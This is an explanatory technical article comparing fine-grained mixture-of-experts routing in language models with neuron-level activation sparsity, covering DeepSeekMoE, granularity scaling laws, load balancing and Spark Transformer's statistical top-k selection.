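# Fine-grained mixture-of-experts and neuron-level activation sparsity: two ways to use only part of a network

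## Two ways to use only part of a feed-forward layer

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Nearly all are transformers, which are stacks of layers that represent each token as a vector, or list of numbers. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then the feed-forward layer (also called the MLP or FFN) processes each token separately. It maps the token's vector to a much wider hidden layer, applies a simple nonlinear function there, and maps the result back to the original width. The units of the hidden layer are called neurons.

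A "dense" transformer uses every weight to process every token, so doubling its parameters roughly doubles the computation per token. Conditional computation avoids this by using only some of the network's parameters for each input and choosing them based on that input. In *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013) wanted to avoid visiting every parameter for every example, so that training much larger models would take no more computation.

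The feed-forward layer is the obvious place to try this, mostly because it holds about two-thirds of a transformer layer's parameters (Liu, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023, *Towards A Unified View of Sparse Feed-Forward Network*). Feed-forward layers also account for the largest share of the floating-point operations (FLOPs), according to Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*. As *Memory-efficient Transformers via Top-k Attention* (2021) notes, the layer applies the same function to each token separately, so skipping a neuron for one token doesn't change what the layer does for the others. Much of the layer's computation also produces zeros. In *Approximating Two-Layer Feedforward Networks for Efficient Transformers*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2023) trained a dense model of 47 million parameters and found that on average fewer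 than 200 of the 2,053 neurons in each layer had a nonzero output.

### The layer as a sum over neurons

Each neuron has two vectors of weights. One, its key **k**, reads from the token's vector **x**; the other, its value **v**, is what the neuron writes to the output. The neuron's activation is a single number, a = f(**k** · **x**), where f is the nonlinear function. The layer's output is then a plain sum:

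y = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

The classic choice for f is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A neuron with zero activation adds nothing to the sum, so skipping its value vector doesn't reduce accuracy. Many recent models instead use a gated function, which computes each activation from two dot products. The sum has the same form, but activations can be negative and are seldom exactly zero, so a method that relies on zeros has to create them.

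A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer looks different at first. It consists of many small feed-forward networks, the experts, and a router, a small learned function that scores the experts for each token and picks the top few. The output is the weighted sum of the selected experts' outputs, in the form that Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, made standard. But each expert is itself a sum over neurons. With experts of two neurons each, the layer reads:

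y = g₁(a₁v₁ + a₂v₂) + g₂(a₃v₃ + a₄v₄) + …

Here g₁, g₂ and so on are the router's weights, which are zero for every expert outside the top few, and the layer never computes the activations inside those experts. Multiply out the brackets, as Liu and colleagues do, and both schemes have one formula:

y = w₁a₁v₁ + w₂a₂v₂ + … + wₙaₙvₙ

When a scheme selects neurons individually, w is 1 for the neurons it keeps and 0 for the rest. In an MoE layer, all the neurons in an expert share the same w, which is that expert's router weight.

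A few choices remain. The first is block size, the number of neurons that share a weight. Liu and colleagues point out that the customary sizes (a single neuron in one research tradition, a full-width feed-forward layer in the other) are mostly historical accidents, and that the mathematics doesn't require them.

The signal that selects a block can be direct, computed from the neurons' keys, or indirect, computed by a separate router. It does not have to be learned. For example, HashLayer, an MoE variant, assigns tokens to experts with a random lookup table.

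The number of selected blocks varies between models. *The power of fine-grained experts* (Boix-Adsera and Rigollet, 2025) lists 1 expert out of 128 for Meta's Llama-4 Maverick and 8 out of 256 for DeepSeek-V3. The number can also be fixed or depend on the input. Shazeer and colleagues keep exactly k experts for every token, whereas with ReLU the number of active neurons varies, and a hard token may activate more of them than an easy one.

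To make networks faster, Bengio, Bacon and colleagues (2015), in *Conditional Computation in Neural Networks for faster models*, switched neurons on and off in contiguous, equal-sized blocks. This left fewer on-off probabilities to compute and let the matrix multiplication skip whole stretches of zeros. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a hidden layer of 16 blocks of 16 neurons, trained towards having one block in sixteen active, made about 2.3% errors. A dense layer with the same 256 neurons made 1.9%, and a dense layer of 32 neurons, which needs a similar amount of arithmetic, made 2.8%. The block layer therefore closed about half the gap between the two dense layers. It did not run noticeably faster on MNIST, where the networks are too small to benefit, but it did on harder image sets. Two years later, Shazeer and colleagues gave a more general reason to switch large parts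 of a network on or off together, which is that graphics processors (GPUs) are much faster at arithmetic than at branching.

### Eight neurons

Selecting neurons in fixed blocks can preserve less of a layer's total activation than selecting the same number individually. Suppose a layer has eight neurons whose activations for some token are 0, 3, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0 and 1, which sum to 6, and the budget allows two neurons. Individual selection takes the 3 and the 2, keeping 5 of the 6. If the neurons are instead grouped into the fixed pairs (0, 3), (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1), the budget allows one pair. The best pair keeps only 3 of the 6 because its other neuron contributes nothing.

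Counting units of activation is fair only if all the value vectors have the same length, an assumption Csordás and colleagues state when they rank neurons by activation. The error is the sum of the omitted terms, so by the triangle inequality its length is at most the sum of their activations times the common length. Keeping the two best neurons therefore gives an error of at most 1 times that length, and keeping the best pair gives at most 3 times. If the last neuron's value vector were ten times as long as the others, ranking by activation would discard the most important neuron in the layer.

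There are 28 ways to choose two neurons out of eight but only 4 ways to choose one pair out of four, so choosing blocks is less flexible than choosing individual neurons. However, it requires scoring only 4 candidates instead of 8. Computing the eight activations exactly takes all eight dot products with the keys, which is half the dense layer's work. If each use of a key, a value or a router vector counts as one operation, the dense layer takes 16 operations, exact neuron selection takes 10 (8 keys and 2 values), and pair selection takes 8 (4 router scores, 2 keys and 2 values).

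The gap is much wider at realistic sizes. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, exact selection of the best 128 still takes 4,224 operations out of 8,192, or about 52%. Splitting the same layer into 64 experts of 64 neurons and picking two takes 320, or about 4%. Csordás and colleagues note that, in general, keeping only the top activations saves less than half of the computation. To save more, a neuron-level scheme has to predict which neurons will matter before computing them.

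The example is unfair in both directions. It favors blocks by assuming that the router finds the best pair, when the router chooses by its own scores, without access to the activations. But it also treats the pairs as fixed. If the 3 and the 2 had been in the same pair, the block scheme would also have kept 5 of 6, and training a network with its blocks in place favors grouping neurons that fire together. For such a network, "3 of 6" isn't quite the right measure, because there is no full sum to approximate. Splitting a dense model into blocks after training loses the most.

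Smaller experts allow more possible selections but require more router scores. If each expert in the example is reduced to one neuron with its own router vector, all 28 selections become available, but the count rises to 12 (8 router scores, 2 keys and 2 values), which is higher than for exact selection. Very small experts therefore need a search method that takes less computation than scoring every expert.

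### Granularity and sparsity

How finely the layer is divided is usually called granularity. Krajewski and colleagues define it as the hidden width of the ordinary feed-forward layer divided by the hidden width of one expert. At granularity 8, each expert is an eighth as wide as the ordinary layer, and the router picks eight times as many experts as at granularity 1. Going from 1 to 8 makes the router larger but otherwise changes neither the total parameters (all that the model stores) nor the active parameters (those it uses for one token).

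Unfortunately the word means several things. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, take twice the width of the token vector as their reference, where the ordinary layer is conventionally four times as wide as that vector, so their values come out at half. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, turn the ratio upside down, and Boix-Adsera and Rigollet use the word for the number of active experts. Suppose a model has token vectors of width 1,024, an ordinary hidden layer of 4,096, and experts of 512 neurons, eight of them active:

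| Definition | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues | ordinary hidden width ÷ expert width | 8 |
| Tian and colleagues | 2 × token-vector width ÷ expert width | 4 |
| Jha and colleagues | expert width ÷ ordinary hidden width | 1/8 |
| Boix-Adsera and Rigollet | number of active experts | 8 |

The agreement between the first and last rows is a coincidence of the example. If the router picked two experts, the last value would fall to 2 and the others would stay put. The differences matter when it comes to advice. Tian and colleagues report that the best granularity lies between 8 and 12, which is 16 to 24 on the scale of Krajewski and colleagues. (To complete the confusion, Csordás and colleagues use the letter G, elsewhere the symbol for granularity, for the number of neurons in an expert.)

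Sparsity is also defined inconsistently. Routing sparsity is the share of experts active for a token, so a lower number means a sparser model. DeepSeek-V3 activates 8 of 256 experts, or 3.1%. Jha and colleagues instead divide total by active, so a higher number means a sparser model. The share of active parameters also differs from the share of active experts. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token, about 5.5%, because attention and other shared parts run for every token.

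Routing sparsity and granularity can be set independently. According to Boix-Adsera and Rigollet, Mixtral 8x7B selects 2 of 8 experts and DBRX selects 4 of 16. Both models use 25% of their experts, but Mixtral has 28 possible combinations and DBRX has 1,820.

Activation sparsity is the share of individual neurons that are zero, or that the scheme treats as zero, for a given token. Here a higher number means more sparsity. The two kinds of sparsity can occur together, as in the pair (0, 3) above, where the router has selected the whole expert but one of its neurons is inactive.

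### What a neuron stands for

People build these models to save computation. The models also matter to people who want to understand what a network is doing, because a part that is active only occasionally might have an identifiable function.

In ordinary networks most neurons have no such job. A neuron is called monosemantic if it responds to one concept and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. The standard explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, which means that the network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap. Features are the concepts a network represents, usually pictured as directions in the space of activations. Superposition works as long as few features are present at once. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) counted about ten stored features in a toy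 dense network with six hidden dimensions.

However, neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Two features at right angles to each other do not interfere, but if their directions lie at 45 degrees to the two neurons that carry them, both neurons respond to both features. Chaudhari and colleagues distinguish superposition from polysemanticity but use "more monosemantic" as shorthand for "less superposition", so their results do not directly concern single neurons.

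One remedy is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a few active entries, called latents, from a large learned dictionary. They hope that each latent stands for one concept even where no neuron does. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) stresses how much data and computing power it takes to train an SAE for every layer. Much of that work would be unnecessary if the model's own units each stood for one concept.

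Herbst and colleagues use k-sparse probing to measure how clean the units are. They pick the k neurons whose average activation differs most between tokens that show a concept and tokens that do not, train a simple classifier on those k activations alone, and test it on held-out tokens. If the classifier does well at k = 1, some neuron appears to be devoted to the concept. But the test can miss other concepts the neuron responds to, because it covers only one concept at a time. For example, a neuron that fires for both closing brackets and days of the week can pass a test for brackets if few of the examples without brackets contain days of the week.

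### Three positions

Some researchers favour routed experts and want to make them smaller. They argue that blocks of neurons suit the hardware, that a router takes little compute, and that splitting experts more finely, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek did in DeepSeekMoE, recovers most of the flexibility lost by using blocks. Others would select neurons individually, because the zeros occur in individual neurons, and they work on predicting those zeros with little compute. A leading example is Google's Spark Transformer, which You, Wu and colleagues (2025) report running with only 8% of its feed-forward neurons active. A third view is that both approaches are the same design with different block sizes and selection signals. The strongest example for this view is PEER, which has over a million experts of one neuron each.

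The shared formula supports the last view algebraically, but it doesn't settle the practical disputes. People disagree about which settings give the best model for a given amount of computation, and about how much a reduction in FLOPs speeds up a model on real hardware, where moving weights through memory can take longer than multiplying them. They also disagree about which route produces units that each represent one thing, which an auditor could then label, monitor or switch off. Herbst and colleagues claim that neurons inside routed experts are less polysemantic than those in dense layers, and that the whole expert is the better unit to study. If experts keep shrinking until each contains one neuron, both claims will be about the same unit.

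## The case for routed experts, and for making them smaller

The main argument for routed experts is that they let a model have more parameters without computing more for each token. Two Korean models illustrate this. A.X K1 has 192 routed experts in each MoE layer and 519 billion parameters in total, according to the *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026). The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes its successor, which has 256 experts and 688 billion parameters. Both models pick eight routed experts and use 33 billion parameters per token.

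The extra experts account for the whole increase. An A.X K2 expert takes token vectors of width 7,168 as input and has a hidden width of 2,048. If it has three weight matrices, as gated feed-forward layers do, it holds 3 × 7,168 × 2,048 parameters, or about 44 million. Sixty-four more experts in each of about 60 layers add 169 billion parameters.

The second argument is that routed experts suit GPUs. The software can gather all the tokens routed to one expert and process them in a single dense matrix multiplication, the operation GPUs do best. With 4,096 tokens in a batch and 8 of 256 experts active per token, the average expert receives 128 tokens. Each expert's neurons are also stored side by side in memory.

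Whichever argument one accepts, the hardware still has to store all the parameters. Wan, Han and colleagues (2026) trained more than 670 MoE models for *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization*, and they account for computation, active parameters and total parameters separately. Three of their configurations need almost the same computation per token but range from 5.28 to 10.02 billion total parameters.

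### One token's path through the layer

DeepSeek-V3 is a good model to follow step by step, because many later developers copied its layer. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the procedure. Each routed expert i has a vector **e**ᵢ of the same width as the token's vector **u**. The router takes the dot product of the two and passes it through a sigmoid, a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

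sᵢ = sigmoid(**u** · **e**ᵢ)

The layer keeps the K experts with the highest scores and divides each of their scores by the sum of all K, so that the weights add up to 1:

gᵢ = sᵢ ÷ (sum of the K selected scores)

It then runs the selected experts and adds their weighted outputs to the token's vector:

output = **u** + (outputs of the shared experts) + (sum of gᵢ × expertᵢ(**u**) over the selected experts)

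Shared experts are experts that every token uses. Suppose there are four routed experts with scores 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, and K is 2. The layer runs the first two and divides their scores by their sum, 1.5, to get weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The router can learn from these weights during training because they vary smoothly with the scores, whereas selection is all-or-nothing and provides no gradient.

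DeepSeek's first fine-grained models scored experts with a softmax, which makes their scores sum to 1. The scoring function has since changed, but the rest of the procedure has been stable.

The hard part is getting the router to use all the experts. A learned router may keep choosing the same few and leave the others without enough training, a failure known as routing collapse (Dai, Deng et al., *DeepSeekMoE*, 2024). Uneven use also wastes hardware, because developers usually spread each layer's experts over many GPUs (64 in DeepSeek-V3), and the other GPUs have to wait for the one that holds the most-used experts.

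The older remedy is to add a penalty to the training objective:

penalty = α × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + fₙPₙ)

Here fᵢ is the share of tokens that select expert i, scaled to equal 1 when use is even, and Pᵢ is that expert's average score across tokens. Training can't adjust f directly, but it can lower P, and it lowers P most for the experts with the highest f. With one expert per token and scores that add up to 1, the sum in brackets is 1 when use is even and n when every token gives its whole score to the same expert. The factor α sets the weight of this sum.

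The penalty conflicts with the main objective by pushing tokens away from the experts that would predict them best. Dai and colleagues used an α of 0.01 in their small models but 0.001 in a larger one, because a higher value made the larger model worse without speeding it up.

DeepSeek-V3 mostly replaces the penalty with a correction to the scores. The router adds a bias to each expert's score when it picks the top K, but computes the weights from the original scores. After every training step, an expert's bias goes down by 0.001 if it received too many tokens and up by 0.001 if it received too few. In the example above, if the first expert is overloaded for 450 steps in a row, its bias falls to −0.45 and its adjusted score to 0.45. If the other biases are still zero, the token now goes to the second and third experts, with weights of 0.55 and 0.45.

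DeepSeek compared the two methods on models with 15.7 billion and 228.7 billion parameters. The bias method did better on most benchmarks. In the larger model, it raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 70.7 to 74.5, but lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, from 68.3 to 67.2.

A further experiment in the same report suggests that the bias method does better because its requirement is looser, not because it avoids a penalty. In models of about one billion parameters, a penalty for uneven use of the experts within each sequence of text gave a loss of 2.258. (Loss is the average error in predicting the next token, so lower is better.) The bias method gave 2.253, and so did a penalty for uneven use over the whole training batch. A batch mixes code, mathematics and prose, so the experts can be evenly busy overall while a single document relies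 on a few of them.

DeepSeek-V3 keeps a very small penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a sequence. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that the common claim that the model has no balance loss is therefore wrong.

### Splitting the experts

Many earlier MoE language models had only a few experts, each as wide as an ordinary feed-forward layer. Dai and colleagues saw two problems with this. With only 8 or 16 experts, each one receives very different kinds of tokens and has to store unrelated knowledge in the same weights. And because processing any token requires some common knowledge, such as basic grammar, several experts end up learning the same things.

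They address the first problem by splitting every expert into m smaller ones and activating m times as many. For example, if a layer activates 2 of its 16 experts, splitting each expert into four quarter-width ones gives 64 experts, of which the layer activates 8. Splitting experts this way enlarges only the router, but it increases the number of possible selections from 120 (16 choose 2) to 4,426,165,368 (64 choose 8).

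That figure is an upper limit on flexibility and doesn't measure how many of the selections are useful. A more modest claim is that if a token needs one quarter of expert 3 and one quarter of expert 11, the coarse layer has to run both experts in full, while the fine layer can run just those two quarters and use the remaining six places for other small experts.

To address the second problem, Dai and colleagues set aside one or more experts as shared experts, which process every token, bypassing the router. They are meant to hold common knowledge so that the routed experts don't each have to. To keep computation constant, the layer activates one fewer routed expert for each shared one. With one shared expert in the example, the router picks 7 of the remaining 63. This cuts the number of possible selections to an eighth (about 553 million), so the argument for shared experts doesn't rest on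 the number of combinations.

The main experiment compared this design with several others, all trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The models had nine layers. Hash Layer assigns each token to one expert by a fixed rule, Switch Transformer uses a learned router that picks one, and GShard uses a learned router that picks two. These three and DeepSeekMoE all had about 2 billion parameters. The comparison also included a small dense model and two larger reference models:

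| Model | Computation per 2K tokens (trillion FLOPs) | Loss on the Pile (varied text) | TriviaQA (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2.9 | 2.060 | 4.9 |
| Hash Layer | 2.9 | 1.932 | 6.5 |
| Switch Transformer | 2.9 | 1.881 | 8.9 |
| GShard | 4.3 | 1.867 | 10.2 |
| DeepSeekMoE (1 shared, 7 of 63 routed) | 4.3 | 1.808 | 16.6 |
| GShard with experts 1.5 times as wide | 5.8 | 1.808 | 15.7 |
| Dense with a feed-forward layer 16 times as wide | 24.6 | 1.806 | 16.5 |

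The first GShard model is the fair comparison because it has the same total and active parameters as DeepSeekMoE. To reach DeepSeekMoE's loss, GShard needed experts 1.5 times as wide and about 35% more computation. The model in the last row uses all of its feed-forward parameters for every token, so Dai and colleagues treat it as an upper bound on how well an MoE layer of the same total size could perform. DeepSeekMoE came within 0.002 of that model's loss with less than a fifth of the computation. They claim that DeepSeekMoE nearly reaches the bound only for models of about 2 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. The gap might be bigger for larger models or longer training.

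DeepSeekMoE both adds shared experts and splits experts into smaller ones, and its ablations test the two changes separately. Adding one shared expert to GShard improved results on most benchmarks. Splitting the experts in two, and then in four, improved overall performance each time, so splitting helped in its own right, at least up to four pieces. The number of shared experts made little difference, with a loss of 1.808 for one, 1.806 for two and 1.811 for four.

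Shared experts have remained more optional. The survey lists Alibaba's Qwen3-235B with 128 experts, 8 of them active and none shared.

DeepSeek then trained a version with 16.4 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens and compared it with its own dense 7B model, trained on the same data. The MoE model used about 40% of the dense model's computation but had more than twice as many parameters to store. It did better on factual recall (64.8 against 59.7 on TriviaQA) and worse on multiple-choice exams (45.0 against 48.2 on MMLU).

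### A scaling law with granularity in it

When Dai and colleagues compared different degrees of splitting, they went no further than quarter-width experts. Krajewski and colleagues wanted a formula for how far to go. They trained over 100 models with granularities from 1 (full-width experts) to 16. Every model had an expansion rate of 64, which means that its MoE layers stored 64 times the parameters of an ordinary feed-forward layer. They fitted this law to the results:

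L = c + (g ÷ G^γ + a) ÷ N^α + b ÷ D^β

L is the loss after training. The constant c, fitted at 0.47, is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The last term is the loss added by limited data, where D is the number of training tokens, b is 30.8 and β is 0.147. The middle term is the loss added by the model's limited size, where N is the total number of parameters outside the embeddings (the tables that turn tokens into vectors) and α is 0.115.

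Granularity, G, appears only in the bracket. With g at 2.1, γ at 0.58 and a at 18.1, the bracket equals 20.2 when G is 1. Each doubling of G shrinks the first term, g/G^γ, by about a third. At G = 8 the bracket is 18.7, and it can never fall below 18.1. Krajewski and colleagues included the constant a because, without it, the law would predict that a small model with infinitely fine experts could reach the lowest possible loss, which they considered implausible.

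The law therefore predicts a lower loss with many small experts when active parameters are fixed. Splitting the experts lowers the only term that contains G, and leaves N, D and the number of parameters a token uses unchanged. The reduction is at most about a tenth of the size term, but adding parameters also reduces the loss slowly, because α is small. With the fitted values, going from G = 1 to G = 8 lowers the loss as much as multiplying the total parameters by about 1.9.

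The router limits how small the experts can usefully be. Its number of weights is the width of the token vector times the number of experts, so it grows in proportion to the granularity G. In a model with token vectors of width 256 and a granularity of 64, there are 4,096 experts, and the router has more weights than all the active experts together. Krajewski and colleagues found that performance got worse at that granularity. In another small model, with about 7 million active parameters, training was fastest in real time at a granularity of 8, because at 16 the routing took more time than the finer experts saved.

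In a wide model, the router adds little compute. A.X K2's router has about 1.8 million weights per layer, less than half a percent of the number its active experts use. So when Krajewski and colleagues include routing compute in the scaling law and solve for the best design, the recommended granularity increases with model size, from 8 at 100 million active parameters to 16 at 1 billion, 32 at 7 billion and 64 at 300 billion.

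Krajewski and colleagues also predict that a well-designed MoE model trained with 10²⁰ FLOPs matches a dense model trained with 20 times as much compute, and that this factor exceeds 40 above 10²⁵ FLOPs. This contradicts a 2022 scaling law by Clark and colleagues, in which the advantage of routing disappeared in large models. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier study training all its models on the same amount of data, which left the large MoE models undertrained.

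The 40-fold figure deserves some caution because it is a long extrapolation from models with at most 3.7 billion parameters. It also counts only computation, although at an expansion rate of 64 the MoE model stores about 43 times as many parameters as it uses for a token. The law has no term for experts that are too small for reasons other than routing, whereas *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) finds that the loss starts rising again beyond about seven active experts.

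### How far developers have gone

Nearly every large open-weight MoE model with a published layer design now uses a version of the DeepSeekMoE layer. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps the small routed experts, the shared experts and the bias method. *K2-Horizon* (2026) follows the same design in models of 36 and 375 billion parameters. The largest example is Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which Kimi (2026) describes as having 2.8 trillion parameters, with 16 of 896 experts active. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) puts its active parameters at 104 billion.

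Few developers state the width of an expert in a form that allows comparison, but the other figures give a rough idea of its size. Almost all the parameters that a token does not use belong to unselected experts. Dividing the unused parameters by the number of unselected experts per layer therefore gives the size of one expert, added up over all the layers:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Routed experts per layer | Active routed experts | One expert, summed over layers |
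|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE 16B (2024) | 16.4 billion | 2.8 billion | 64 | 6 | 0.23 billion |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 256 | 8 | 2.6 billion |
| A.X K1 (2026) | 519 billion | 33 billion | 192 | 8 | 2.6 billion |
| A.X K2 (2026) | 688 billion | 33 billion | 256 | 8 | 2.6 billion |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 896 | 16 | 3.1 billion |

Kimi K2, the predecessor of Kimi K3, falls in between, activating 8 of its 384 experts, according to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*.

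The number of experts has grown fourteenfold since DeepSeekMoE 16B, but the experts have not become smaller in absolute terms and are small only relative to the models that contain them. Kimi K3 has somewhat smaller experts within each layer than A.X K2 (about 33 million parameters against 43 million), because it has 93 layers to A.X K2's 61. But developers since DeepSeek-V3 have mostly added experts of roughly the same size and run a smaller share of them (3.1% in DeepSeek-V3 and 1.8% in Kimi K3), which changes routing sparsity more than granularity.

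Actual granularity is also well below what Krajewski and colleagues recommend. A.X K2's experts are each a ninth as wide as the model's dense layers, which have a hidden width of 18,432. Each token goes through eight routed experts and one shared expert, which together are as wide as one dense layer. By the strict definition, which takes an ordinary layer to be four times as wide as the token vector, the granularity is 14. Under Krajewski and colleagues' law, it would be about 32 for a model of this size. Dai and colleagues give the practical reason for not splitting experts further, which is that very small experts use the hardware poorly, though they expected larger models to allow finer splitting.

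Developers also treat the first layers differently. DeepSeekMoE 16B keeps its first layer dense because the load there was especially slow to even out, and K2-Horizon's MoE models keep the first three dense. DeepSeek-V4 uses experts from the first layer, but in the early layers a fixed formula replaces the router and assigns experts based on the token's ID.

### What the builders claim about specialisation

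DeepSeek's researchers presented small experts as a way to get specialised ones. They call the goal "ultimate expert specialization" in their paper's subtitle, meaning that each expert should hold focused knowledge that does not overlap with what other experts hold.

The paper's evidence mostly concerns how much the experts' knowledge overlaps. One test blocked the highest-scoring routed experts for each token, so the router had to use its next choices. The loss rose more in DeepSeekMoE than in the GShard model with wider experts, though both started from the same loss. This suggests that DeepSeekMoE's experts overlap less, because the next choices were worse substitutes for the blocked ones. Another test switched off the shared expert and ran one more routed expert in its place, and the loss rose from 1.808 to 2.414. This confirms that the trained model depends on its shared expert, as expected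 of a part that processed every token during training. It doesn't show how well the model would have done if it had been trained without a shared expert.

DeepSeekMoE cites how few experts the model needs as evidence that they are focused. With only four routed experts active, the model roughly matched GShard's loss, and another model, trained from scratch with three routed experts and one shared expert active, beat GShard with half the active expert parameters. These results are good evidence that the active parameters are more useful for the token being processed, but indirect evidence about what any expert contains.

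The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* comes closer to measuring what content each expert handles. It compares how much each expert is used for different kinds of text in two 16-billion-parameter models, and finds larger differences between domains in the model balanced with biases. Kimi reports that Kimi K3 has about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of Kimi K2, but this figure includes the effects of changes to attention and other parts as well as the larger pool of experts.

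These results don't show what any individual expert does or what the neurons inside it respond to. An expert can be irreplaceable and still do several unrelated things. A heavy load from one domain doesn't show that an expert has a single function either, because an expert that handles much of the code in a test set may use the same weights for legal prose.

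## The case for selecting individual neurons

In ReLU transformers, most feed-forward neurons output zero for any given token, although nobody designed the models to be sparse. Researchers call this the lazy neuron phenomenon, and You and colleagues cite earlier work that found it in T5, a language model, and ViT, an image model. A scheme that selects neurons individually can skip all the inactive neurons. You and colleagues argue that grouping neurons into experts loses flexibility, which makes MoE models perform worse than dense models with the same number of parameters.

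### Why recent models have few exact zeros

Most recent models have replaced ReLU with smooth functions such as GELU and SiLU. SiLU multiplies its input by the sigmoid of that input. If the input is −1, ReLU returns 0 and SiLU returns about −0.27. If it is −3, SiLU still returns about −0.14.

These models also use gated layers, in which each neuron has two keys, **g** and **u**:

a = f(**g** · **x**) × (**u** · **x**)

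A gated layer still produces zeros if f is ReLU, because the activation is zero whenever **g** · **x** is negative. If f is SiLU, the gate value is usually small but not zero, and multiplying it by a large second factor can still give the neuron a significant effect. Skipping a neuron then changes the output, so it is useful only if the model still performs well with that change.

### The cost of finding the inactive neurons

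The other obstacle, as in the eight-neuron example, is that computing the activations takes much of the work that skipping neurons should save. The problem is worse in a gated layer, which has two sets of keys. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* that computing every gate value takes about a third of the layer's work, and computing every activation takes about two-thirds.

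Suppose 90% of the neurons are inactive. A method that computes all the activations and then skips value vectors saves 30% of the work. One that computes only the gate values first saves 60%. A predictor, usually a small extra network that predicts in advance which neurons will be inactive, could save close to 90%. But it takes some computation, needs training, and is sometimes wrong.

One remedy is to return to ReLU, either by training with it from the start or by swapping it into a trained model and training a little longer. ReLUfication swaps it into a trained model, and ProSparse adds a penalty on large activations to produce more zeros. Another remedy is thresholding, which sets small values to zero. CATS does this to the gate values of a trained model without further training.

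Top-k selection keeps the k largest values, so developers can choose the exact level of sparsity. However, finding the largest values usually involves sorting, which is slow on the chips used for training. You et al. found that a standard top-k routine made training more than ten times slower, even when they set it to find only half of the true top values. HiRE combines top-k with a predictor, a compressed approximation of the key matrix.

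You and colleagues collected published results for these methods:

| Method | Model | Inactive neurons | Loss of quality | Reduction in feed-forward FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLUfication | Llama 7B | 62% | 1.9% | 42% |
| ProSparse | Llama 2 7B | 88% | 1.1% | 59% |
| CATS | Mistral 7B | 50% | 1.5% | 33% |
| HiRE | PaLM 2 1B | 80% | 0.8% | 60% |
| Spark Transformer | Gemma-2 2B | 92% | 0.9% | 72% |

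The first three methods compute every gate value, so their savings are about two-thirds of the share of inactive neurons. HiRE avoids this limit but doubles the compute needed for training. The quality figures come from different sets of benchmarks, so small differences between them mean little.

### Spark Transformer

Instead of adding a predictor, You and colleagues turn part of the layer into one. They split the token's vector, of width d, into its first r entries, **x**₁, and the remaining entries, **x**₂. Each neuron's key splits at the same place, into **p** and **m**. The layer then works as follows:

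1. For every neuron, it computes a score, s = **p** · **x**₁.
2. It finds a threshold θ that about k of the scores exceed. Each score above θ becomes t = s − θ, and every other score becomes zero.
3. For the selected neurons only, it computes a = GELU(t) × (**m** · **x**₂) and adds a**v** to the output.

The two dot products are multiplied, as in a gated layer, rather than added, as in an ordinary layer. GELU returns 0 for an input of 0, so every neuron below the threshold has an activation of exactly zero. Because the score is part of the activation, it identifies these inactive neurons exactly, whereas an added predictor only estimates which they are. The drawback is that the choice of neurons depends on only part of the token's vector.

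With n neurons, a dense layer takes 4dn FLOPs per token. Spark Transformer's layer takes:

2rn + 2(d − r)k + 2dk

You and colleagues tested the design on Gemma-2 2B, an open Google model with token vectors of width 2,304. They replaced its gated layers, which have 9,216 neurons each, with layers of 13,824 neurons. The number of parameters stays the same because each neuron now has two vectors of weights instead of three. They set r to 1,024 and k to 1,106, which is 8% of the neurons. The formula then gives these counts for one layer:

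| Step | Computing everything (million FLOPs) | Skipping inactive neurons (million FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, **p** · **x**₁ | 28.3 | 28.3 |
| Second factor, **m** · **x**₂ | 35.4 | 2.8 |
| Adding up value vectors | 63.7 | 5.1 |
| Total | 127.4 | 36.2 |

Computing the scores takes up 78% of the remaining FLOPs, so activating even fewer neurons would save little. Even with no active neurons, the layer would need 22% of the original FLOPs. A smaller r would reduce this computation, but in You and colleagues' short training runs, quality was best with r at 1,024, close to half the width of the vector. Quality was about the same with 5% to 10% of neurons active and got worse at 3%.

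### Finding the top 8% without sorting

You and colleagues call their way of finding the threshold statistical top-k. It treats a layer's scores as a sample from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) and calculates where the top k should begin:

θ = mean + standard deviation × Q(1 − k/n)

Q is the quantile function of the standard Gaussian, which gives the value that a chosen share of the distribution falls below. For 8% active neurons, Q(0.92) is about 1.41. If a layer's scores have a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 2, the threshold is about 2.3. A score of 3.3 then becomes 1, and a score of 2 becomes 0. The method needs only the mean and standard deviation, which take about two operations per neuron to compute.

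Subtracting the threshold also makes training smoother. If selected neurons kept their full scores, a score that rose slightly past 2.3 would jump from 0 to 2.3. With the subtraction, it starts from 0, and You and colleagues found that this improved quality.

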